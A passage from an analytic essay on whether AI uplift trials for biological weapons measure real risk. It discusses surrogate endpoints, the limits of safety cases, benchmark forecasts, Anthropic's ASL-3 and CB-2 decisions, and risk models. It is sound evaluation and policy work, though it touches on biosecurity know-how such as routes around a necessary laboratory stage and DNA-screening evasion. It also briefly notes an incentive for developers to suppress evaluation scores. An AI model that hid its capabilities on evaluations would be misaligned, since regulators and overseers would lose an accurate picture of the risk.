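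Project Bacchus therefore tested acquisition and detection in practice, which no uplift trial has done. It did not test delivery, and the builders were government experts who had no reason to fear arrest, so we can infer little from their success about how beginners would do. The project also used harmless substitutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the podcast that experience with one agent helps little with another, so the factory might not have worked as well with a dangerous one. The same doubt applies to the harmless virus in Active Site's trial.

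Researchers could observe the real outcome only by testing acquisition. Congressional auditors set up a fictitious company and bought surplus laboratory equipment from the Defense Department, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This proved that such a purchase was possible. In 2025, according to Hindustan Times, a team at Microsoft designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to test whether companies that sell DNA would catch dangerous orders. The team made none of the sequences because it had heard that doing so might look like an attempt to develop a weapon. It could therefore show that a sequence got through the screening, but not that the sequence would have worked.

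### Which way the omissions bias a trial

Leaving out stages can make a trial overstate or understate uplift. Detection is one example, because AI could make it more or less likely.

Suppose AI doubles a group's chance of making a weapon from 5% to 10%, but the group uses a commercial chatbot whose provider monitors conversations for misuse. If this raises the chance of getting caught before an attack from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of success falls from 2.5% to 2%. A laboratory trial that leaves out the risk of getting caught would measure a ratio of 2 between the chances of success with and without AI, when the true ratio is 0.8.

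Now suppose AI doesn't change whether a group can make the weapon but cuts the work from twelve months to six. If the police have a 5% chance of catching the group each month, its chance of remaining free until the work is done is

Without AI: 0.95¹² ≈ 54%

With AI: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

A trial long enough for everyone to finish would find no difference in success rates, even though AI had made an attack about 1.36 times as likely. To detect this increase, researchers would have to measure how long people took and know how time affects the risk of discovery.

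Whether a trial is more likely to overstate or understate what AI adds depends on the threat model. A laboratory trial probably overstates it for a lone beginner. The researchers supply the equipment and materials and divide the work into manageable tasks, so he never meets the obstacles that would stop him outside the trial. If he needed AI to complete the laboratory stage, he may also lack the skill to continue alone. A planning trial has the same bias for anyone who couldn't carry out the plan.

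A novice laboratory trial is more likely to understate uplift for a patient group with trained biologists. Such a group may need little help at the bench but a good deal with buying, scheduling and coordination, and it can pay outsiders to do some of the remaining work. A planning trial might come closer to measuring that help, but only if the participants have similar training and the graders score the whole operation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching how working scientists use AI and where it fails, which would give better evidence about trained users than a trial with novices can. But scientists in an open laboratory don't have to hide their work, so observing them wouldn't show how AI affects a group that does.

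## Can a surrogate task be validated if the real outcome is never observed?

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. A trial that counts deaths can take many years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Statisticians call this a surrogate endpoint and have a well-developed theory of when it can replace the true endpoint.

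### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. For outcomes that either happen or don't, let *Z* stand for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true endpoint. Prentice's main criterion is then:

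P(*T* given *S* and *Z*) = P(*T* given *S*)

In words, once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't help us predict the true outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about that outcome:

P(*T* given *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

Prentice wrote his own version for events over time. If λ(*t*) is the death rate at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate history and *Z* is the treatment, the main criterion becomes λ(*t*; *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t*; *S*), so patients with the same surrogate history must die at the same rate whichever treatment they had. Later accounts, such as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, also require the treatment to change both the surrogate and the true endpoint. To check all these requirements, researchers need data from trials that recorded the surrogate and the true endpoint.

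The example of the 1,000 attackers has the same structure. The treatment is AI access, the surrogate is passing the laboratory stage, and the true endpoint is a finished weapon. Nobody who fails the stage can finish, so Prentice's criterion reduces to Reynolds's condition that, among people who pass, those who had AI must complete the remaining work as often as those who didn't. The criterion fails if AI helps or hinders people after the stage the trial covers. Prentice describes such effects as pathways that bypass the surrogate.

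A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a laboratory task could be a fair surrogate when testing a chatbot that explains techniques, but a poor one when testing an AI agent that also keeps a whole project organised.

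His discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to choose a surrogate. Suppose researchers count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women who don't meet it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that women who do meet it have the same risk whether or not they were screened. Similarly, a laboratory task in an uplift trial has to be easy enough that people who fail it have almost no chance of making a weapon, and hard enough that everyone who passes has the same chance of making one, with or without AI.

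Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criteria. He cited a large heart disease trial in which the groups came to differ in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths did not appear. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main criterion a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that verifying it is not straightforward.

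Statisticians began to pool many trials, partly because one trial rarely has enough data. Weir and Taylor (2022) describe this meta-analytic approach in *Informed decision‐making*. Each trial gives two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint. The trial-level *R*² is the proportion of the variation in the true-endpoint effects explained by the surrogate effects. It ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

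Statisticians also calculate an individual-level *R*², which measures how closely patients' surrogate results track their own true outcomes. According to British guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor, this isn't sufficient by itself. People who do well at a harmless laboratory exercise would probably also be better than average at making a weapon, because they are more capable. But an AI system that doubles success at the exercise wouldn't necessarily double success at making the weapon.

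Researchers can use the same pooled data to calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let them conclude that the true endpoint also improves. With this number, researchers studying weapons uplift could judge how much uplift on a harmless task should worry people. But calculating it requires trials that measured the real outcome.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

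After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch gives the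 final count of deaths after an average of ten months.

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The death rate was about 2.4 times as high with the drugs. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to control, caused two-thirds of the deaths. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

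In Prentice's terms, the drugs apparently affected survival by a pathway that bypassed the extra heartbeats. The surrogate had a plausible mechanism behind it, and the drugs reduced the extra heartbeats as doctors intended. Measuring the heartbeats more precisely, or in more patients, would not have revealed the danger, which doctors discovered by counting deaths. The trial counted deaths only in certain patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied.

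Nobody can check the surrogate task in a weapons trial against the real outcome. Past weapons programmes left a record of real outcomes, but they didn't use AI or have control groups. Researchers have suggested several substitutes for this check.

### Failure at a necessary step

The necessity condition in *Declare and Justify* is that nobody can do the dangerous task without being able to do the surrogate. Researchers can use this condition without ever observing the real outcome, which is its great advantage. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses this reasoning to justify its main outcome, arguing that a person who fails any one of the three core tasks would fail to construct a virus from beginning to end.

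*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what else such an argument needs when a model is tested alone. Evaluators must list the strategies that could lead to a catastrophe, and choose proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them couldn't carry out those strategies either. The model must fail the tasks even after being trained on them, and remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use. The evaluators must also be about as good as the attackers at thinking of strategies.

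The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Barnett and Thiergart point out that one path the evaluators did not anticipate is enough to undermine the argument. Suppose that none of the 1,000 attackers can pass the laboratory stage, even with AI. If the stage is necessary, nobody makes a weapon. But attackers might be able to avoid it, for example by paying somebody else to do that part. If 50 people find this route without AI and 200 find it with AI, and 2% of them complete the rest, the number of weapons rises from one to four. The trial's finding that everyone fails the laboratory stage would be correct, but the successful attackers would have skipped that stage.

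With the symbols used earlier, the chance of success has two parts:

P(*W* given *A*) = P(*W* and *S* given *A*) + P(*W* and not *S* given *A*)

The necessity condition amounts to the claim that the last term is zero.

Active Site's own counts show how far off we could be if we used the individual success rate as a limit on what a small group could do. A project may require all three core tasks without requiring each person in it to complete all three. In the AI group, 12 people completed the cloning task, 14 produced the virus, and four did both. If we form teams of three at random from that group, about 22% of the teams contain at least one person who completed the cloning and at least one who produced the virus. That is about four times the 5.2% of individuals who did everything. The figure for the control group is almost the same, so the calculation gives no sign of uplift. It also ignores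 the difficulty of joining the tasks together.

Even when the condition holds, it shows only that the chance of making a weapon can't be higher than the chance of passing a necessary stage. To conclude from a null result that AI adds nothing, we would need to know that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it has affected the surrogate, a stronger condition that Weir and Taylor call causal necessity. A laboratory stage can be necessary for making a weapon without meeting this condition, as in the earlier example where AI helped only people who had already passed. People reassured by a null result are relying on causal necessity, usually without saying so.

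Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest a sensible way to handle such assumptions in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which they wrote for cyberattacks. When developers replace a claim about real attacks with a claim about a set of test tasks, they state separately that the tasks are representative, and support that statement with expert opinion or experiments. They also list "defeaters", specific ways the argument could fail. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the claim that a proxy task is necessary when the worry is human misuse, provided the evaluators understand the possible routes as well as attackers do. Experts can give good reasons to think a list of routes is complete, but no experiment can prove it, because someone could still find a route that isn't on the list.

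### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how closely a permitted task resembles the dangerous one. In their example, experts rate each task on 18 features in four groups: the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge it involves, the resources it needs, and its risks, such as how easily others could detect the activity and how far the harm could spread. A formula then converts two tasks' ratings into a similarity score.

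Researchers would then test how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on others. Under the proposal, the predictions should reach an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25 on tasks within a set range of similarity. "Out-of-sample" means that researchers didn't use those tasks to work out the relationship.

An *R*² of 0.25 leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose uplift on a group of similar tasks averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1. A proxy that just meets the standard reduces the typical prediction error from 1 to √0.75, or about 0.87. If it predicts an uplift of 2, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7. The paper's appendix is even more lenient, recommending a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an *R*² of only about 0.06.

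Meeting even the lenient standard would take many trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero, researchers would need to measure uplift on both tasks in about 120 pairs. Detecting a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.25, would take about 30 pairs. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine published evaluations of harmful uplift.

Their worked example compares a protocol for making a harmless protein with a plan for acquiring materials that have dangerous uses. The similarity score is 0.78, which their model converts into an 88% probability that the first task is a valid proxy for the second. They say they assumed the model's parameters for illustration. With the same parameters, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still get a 68% probability. The similarity formula also needs repair, because doubling all its weights halves the score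 of any two tasks. These faults are fixable, and the paper presents the scheme as a starting point.

In the example, the two tasks' ratings differ by at most 0.2 on every feature in the first three groups, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features. This gap in risk is a harder problem to fix. Researchers choose permitted tasks because they carry little risk, so the forbidden task will always be much riskier. The target in the example is another surrogate, because researchers can ask people to write it and experts can grade it.

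Researchers can validate a surrogate only with permitted tasks, so they can learn how well one harmless task predicts another but must assume that the relationship holds for a task on which they have no data. Vaccaro and colleagues call this step extending the findings to "dissimilar target tasks". The assumption might be right, because if uplift depends mainly on a task's complexity and the skill it takes, the features that make a task dangerous may not matter. But people who work in secret can't ask for help freely, dangerous materials may need different handling, and a model that explains a harmless procedure may refuse to explain a harmful one.

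The method is more useful for rejecting surrogates than for approving them. Researchers could compare several AI systems by asking people to use them to plan a harmless laboratory project and then carry it out. If the systems that most improved the plans weren't the ones that most improved the laboratory results, plan scores would be a poor guide to practical uplift even on a harmless project, and there would be little reason to trust them for weapons.

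### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

New models appear faster than anyone can run trials. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was in progress, as Righetti notes in his post for METR. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

*U* = β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ

Here *U* is the uplift from a model, each *BM* is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much the forecast uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and apply them to a new model's scores. They would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift crosses a threshold.

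SecureBio makes a similar suggestion in its post on the evidence hierarchy, which it calls "correlates of uplift". Researchers start by recording what went wrong for participants. If one model guided people past a common mistake and another failed to, researchers can check whether a benchmark question about the same method also separates the two models. This has an advantage over a regression on total scores because it gives a reason for the correlation.

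Building a benchmark can cost as much as running a trial. Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The saving comes from rerunning the benchmark on each new model, and it shrinks if models soon reach the maximum score. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. He restricts this to models whose release a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

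There is too little data so far to fit such a regression. For one series of Anthropic tests on reconstructing a virus, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Newer models tend to score higher on benchmarks of all kinds, so almost any benchmark would seem to predict this increase. A regression on three benchmarks would nearly always fit all three figures exactly, whatever the benchmarks measured.

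The forecast also depends on which trials researchers use to fit it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on test questions. A regression fitted to such trials would have badly overestimated how much models from the same period helped novices in Active Site's laboratory.

If the regression is fitted to laboratory trials instead, the argument risks going in a circle. Critics rejected benchmarks because nobody had shown how the scores relate to danger, and asked for uplift trials. Once benchmarks forecast the trials, a benchmark stands in for a trial that itself stands in for a weapon. Two strong correlations in a row don't guarantee a third. If *r* is the correlation between a benchmark and uplift in the laboratory, and *q* is the correlation between laboratory uplift and uplift in making a weapon, the correlation between the benchmark and the weapon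 can be anywhere in the range

*rq* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *q*²))

When *r* and *q* are both 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1. Researchers could estimate *r* with enough trials, but they cannot estimate *q*.

Checking benchmarks against laboratory trials would still be an improvement, because it would show what a score means for people doing physical work. But a "correlate of uplift" established this way would not have the same standing as the medical "correlates of protection" it is named after, which are immune measurements that predict whether a vaccine will work. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes how statisticians test these measurements with Prentice's criteria and the meta-analytic approach, using data on who became ill.

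A correlate of uplift could also stop predicting uplift once people rely on it. SecureBio warns that when a score affects regulation, a developer has a reason to suppress the score while the underlying ability keeps growing. Forecasts based on the βs from earlier trials would then be too low.

### Agreement between imperfect measures

Cronbach and Meehl proposed looking at the whole pattern of results when no criterion is available. Written plans, test questions and laboratory tasks have different weaknesses, so if all three showed similar uplift, it would be harder to blame the result on the wording of a plan or the choice of questions.

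So far, the three kinds of test don't agree. For models from around mid-2025, AI raised plan scores and accuracy on test questions by much larger factors than the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. This is good evidence that the tests don't all measure one general ability that AI raises by a fixed factor, but it doesn't show which test comes closest to the real danger. The laboratory result deserves the most weight for physical work, though this judgement rests only on how closely the tasks resemble that work. Planning trials may more closely resemble the organisational work that laboratory trials leave out.

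Agreement between tests would also be weaker evidence if the tests shared a flaw. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of each test's 20% comes from a common cause, for example because none of them covers the stage where AI helps most, all three miss it about 10% of the time. In the existing trials, the researchers set the goal, the participants are volunteers, and nobody has to avoid the police. Another trial with the same features would add less evidence than a weaker study with different ones, such as observations of how trained scientists use AI in their own projects.

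### Predictions made before the results

Predicting a trial's result is a harder test of a theory than explaining it afterwards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute asked them what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's trial, and collected their answers after the trial had started but before the results were in. The table gives the median answers, from which the ratios are calculated.

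| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest effect of AI, which is closest to what the trial found. The virologists overestimated novices' general ability more than how much the chatbots would help. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so neither ranking is reliable.

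The forecasts made the result more informative, because without them people could have said afterwards that they had never expected much from AI in a laboratory. The result counts against the expectation that models with excellent benchmark scores would greatly help novices in the laboratory, but it does not test the link between laboratory work and weapons.

The survey also asked about that second link, and most respondents thought success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus. They also estimated the risk that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found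 that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

Parry and colleagues infer that the trial's design "appears to capture an important dimension of biorisk". The survey shows that informed people treat the trial as relevant and roughly how much it would change their minds, but not whether they are right to do so. Most of them had just been wrong about a much easier question. Their estimates of the outbreak risk moved closer together in the second survey, but that could be because of the trial's results or because they had also seen each other's forecasts.

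Some of their new predictions can be tested. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 is that 7% of the AI group will complete the core tasks, and a new trial could show that this is far too low. The outbreak forecasts are much harder to score. If there is no such outbreak in 2028, a person who gave it a 0.1% chance will look just as right as one who gave it 1%.

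## Do decisions made on these trials fit what the trials measured?

Companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone has validated a surrogate task, but they may still decide well. If validity depends on how a score is used, as Messick argued, the same trial can be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another. For example, a rough test may be good enough for choosing whom to interview but not whom to dismiss.

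People who cite uplift trials usually make one of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI helps people with the surrogate task | A randomised trial with enough participants |
| Nobody can yet rule out that AI gives people a dangerous ability | Results that leave the danger plausible, and a rule that puts the burden of proof on safety |
| AI has raised the risk of an attack by a stated amount | The effect on real attempts, the number of people who would try, and the harm if they succeed |

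A worse trial makes the second claim easier to defend, because a trial with three participants, for example, rules out almost nothing. The claim therefore justifies a precaution only if other evidence makes the danger plausible and the precaution's burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

Let *p* be the chance that a model without extra safeguards leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

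*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If safeguards would prevent half of a loss 1,000 times their cost, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss, *p*, is above 0.2%. A developer who knew only that *p* was between 1% and 30% would have a very poor estimate of the risk but sufficient reason to add the safeguards. To justify removing them, the developer would have to show that *p* was below 0.2%, which no trial of the size published so far could do.

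### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards for any model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy also requires them if the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic could therefore justify the safeguards without showing that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

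In the acquisition trial, one of several tests, small groups wrote plans for obtaining a weapon. Anthropic published thresholds for most of the tests.

| Test | Stated threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans written by people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology tasks done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out concern, above 80% confirms it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
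| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of LAB-Bench questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
| Designing DNA that works and passes suppliers' screening | Both at once | Never both |
| Probing by outside experts | None, the experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk at some stages |

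The trial's uplift ratio of 2.53 was acceptable under the stated threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution is justified because the ratio is uncertain. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If they are confidence intervals, the range is wider.

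The upper threshold was impossible to reach because the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the AI group would have had to average 105%. Anthropic describes uplift trials as typical of "rule-in" evaluations, the demanding tests used to show that a model has crossed a threshold. This trial could help rule out a dangerous ability, but no result could have met Anthropic's own standard for confirming one.

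The decision did not depend on the trial. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stricter safeguards on its next top model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and it wanted to start improving them. It also cited Opus 4's better results on proxy tasks and reports from outside testers, some of whom found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

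Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3, and that it might return to the ordinary safeguards if further testing showed they were enough. It also wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Citing the decision as proof that Opus 4 made an attack 2.5 times as likely goes beyond what Anthropic claimed.

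The decision about Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, gets less attention but required stronger evidence, because Anthropic kept the model under the ordinary safeguards, which meant ruling out the dangerous ability. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks. Anthropic emphasised that both scores were below the 80% line, but they fall in the middle zone, where its rules call for further evaluation.

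The acquisition trial and the outside experts therefore mattered more for Sonnet 4. Its trial result of 1.70 looks comfortably below 2.8. On the same assumptions as before, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, but if the published margins are confidence intervals, it reaches about 3. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the one it released. The outside experts found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly below Opus 4, which supports the decision. Still, the trial was better suited to justifying precautions for Opus 4 than to showing that Sonnet 4 didn't need them.

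### Expert judgement in 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, the February 2026 version of its policy puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. The company now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A CB-1 model could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. A CB-2 model could supply the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to create a new weapon.

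Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, and Anthropic has treated several later models, including Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 abilities. The harder decisions are now about CB-2, so Anthropic would learn little from a trial with undergraduates. For Mythos Preview, the company relied on trials judged by experts and on experts' accounts of the model's weaknesses. The summary *CB Threat Models* reports that the model tends to over-engineer and cannot tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

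Such judgements get harder as models improve. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in their card, copied in *Claude Fable 5*. The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the description of CB-2, and the difference depends on how much help is enough to count and whether the weapon is new, neither of which any existing trial measures.

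For less capable releases, Anthropic often reasons by comparison. In its *System Card* (2026), it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and it made a similar argument for Claude Sonnet 5. This is sensible, because benchmarks are better at ranking two models than at measuring danger. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about the stronger model. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4, it warned that gradual changes can make it hard to notice when a model crosses a threshold, so it declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence of safety.

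An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed that this later model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But the reviewers thought the finding depended too much on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The humans had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a text allowance that the reviewers priced at $50.

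They complained mainly that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, though it had let outsiders test the model for other risks. The lack of an independent check matters more for expert judgement than for a benchmark, because another team can rerun a benchmark but would need the transcripts, the grading criteria and somebody with comparable expertise to check a judgement.

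OpenAI and Google also act before they have proof. OpenAI's "High" level for biology roughly corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training, and its "Critical" level to the threshold for helping experts develop new threats (see *AI and biological risk*). In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that they reached that level. It first assigned a Critical level in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, but for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated network and see whether it gets in, which is much closer to the real outcome than anything biologists can test.

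In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). These lead to assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. With more than one level, the company can match its response to the strength of the evidence instead of waiting for one decisive test.

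These policies don't require anyone to run an uplift trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic. OpenAI's published trial tested GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old.

### Trials that finish after the release

Luca Righetti thinks that a shortage of skilled staff limits trials like Active Site's more than the $1.9 million cost does. In his February 2026 post for METR, he writes that the trial took over a year of dedicated work by a team of four, which included designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. Companies typically plan to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training.

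A trial like this therefore can't inform the first release of the models it tests. It can show whether the benchmarks developers relied on were misleading, and whether a company should change the safeguards on a model it still controls.

Reassuring results also go out of date sooner than alarming ones. If mid-2025 models had tripled the number of novices who finished the core tasks, we could expect the stronger models of 2026 to help at least as much. But finding no clear effect in 2025 doesn't assure us that there will be none in 2026. Developers who cite a null result in support of a release need to show that the new model is no more useful for the task than the old one, which means relying on benchmarks again.

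The control group's results may last longer. Righetti says experts used to disagree strongly about what novices could do unaided, and the trial established a baseline. He also notes that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, and suggests recruiting continuously as new models appear. Recruiting only a new AI group and comparing it with the 2025 control group would save money, but it would give up random assignment, and any difference could come from the new participants or from better search tools.

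Righetti says such trials are perhaps "first among equals" but wants policymakers to consider all the evidence, since nobody knows yet whether the trials overstate or understate real effects. Active Site's trial also covered only one threat model, a novice who wants to do laboratory work. A trial of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before.

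He also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because filters take months to build and test. That was one of Anthropic's reasons for activating ASL-3 early. Some of the most important decisions will therefore come before the best evidence, however well researchers run their trials.

### From uplift to risk

Governments that have to weigh biological attacks against other dangers want to know how much AI raises the risk, and they can't learn that from general statements. Anthropic's ASL-3 report quotes the International AI Safety Report of 2025 on AI advances "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development". That could be true whether the risk had risen tenfold or the remaining barriers had kept it unchanged.

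In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how the yearly chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group would change if AI passed two tests. First, a randomised trial finds that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. Second, AI helps people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would rate as satisfactory. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

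The model multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could make the virus, the share who would then try, and the chances of the later stages. These are some of his central estimates:

| Group | People | Could make the virus, without and with AI | Would try in a year, per million, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% and 40% | 0.3 and 0.3 |
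| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% and 11% | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% and 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 |

An uplift trial could inform only the third column, and only if success with a harmless virus is a good predictor of success with a dangerous one. The estimate depends heavily on the attempt rates in the last column. If they were all ten times lower, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.1% instead of 1%. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the attempt rate in the two larger groups. With these central figures, that assumption accounts for about half of the increase in expected attempts. No trial can check this assumption, because all of them leave out intent.

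Righetti gives a wide 90% range for the yearly chance with AI, from 0.15% to 13%, but even its lower end is as high as his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but his numbers may have influenced theirs.

The estimate can still help with a decision. Righetti puts the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He also states his first threshold in percentage points. These suit a risk estimate better than a ratio because the same ratio can mean many extra successes or very few.

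The conclusion from Active Site's trial depends on the standard. The trial could not rule out that AI doubled the share of novices who completed the core tasks. But the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher with AI, which excludes a 10-point gain. This is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models were below Righetti's first threshold for similar novices in an eight-week project. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) also treat evaluation as a test of whether a threshold is exceeded.

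A survey takes a different route by asking people for the final number directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading general forecasters. They asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various conditions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, these were the experts' median answers:

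| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
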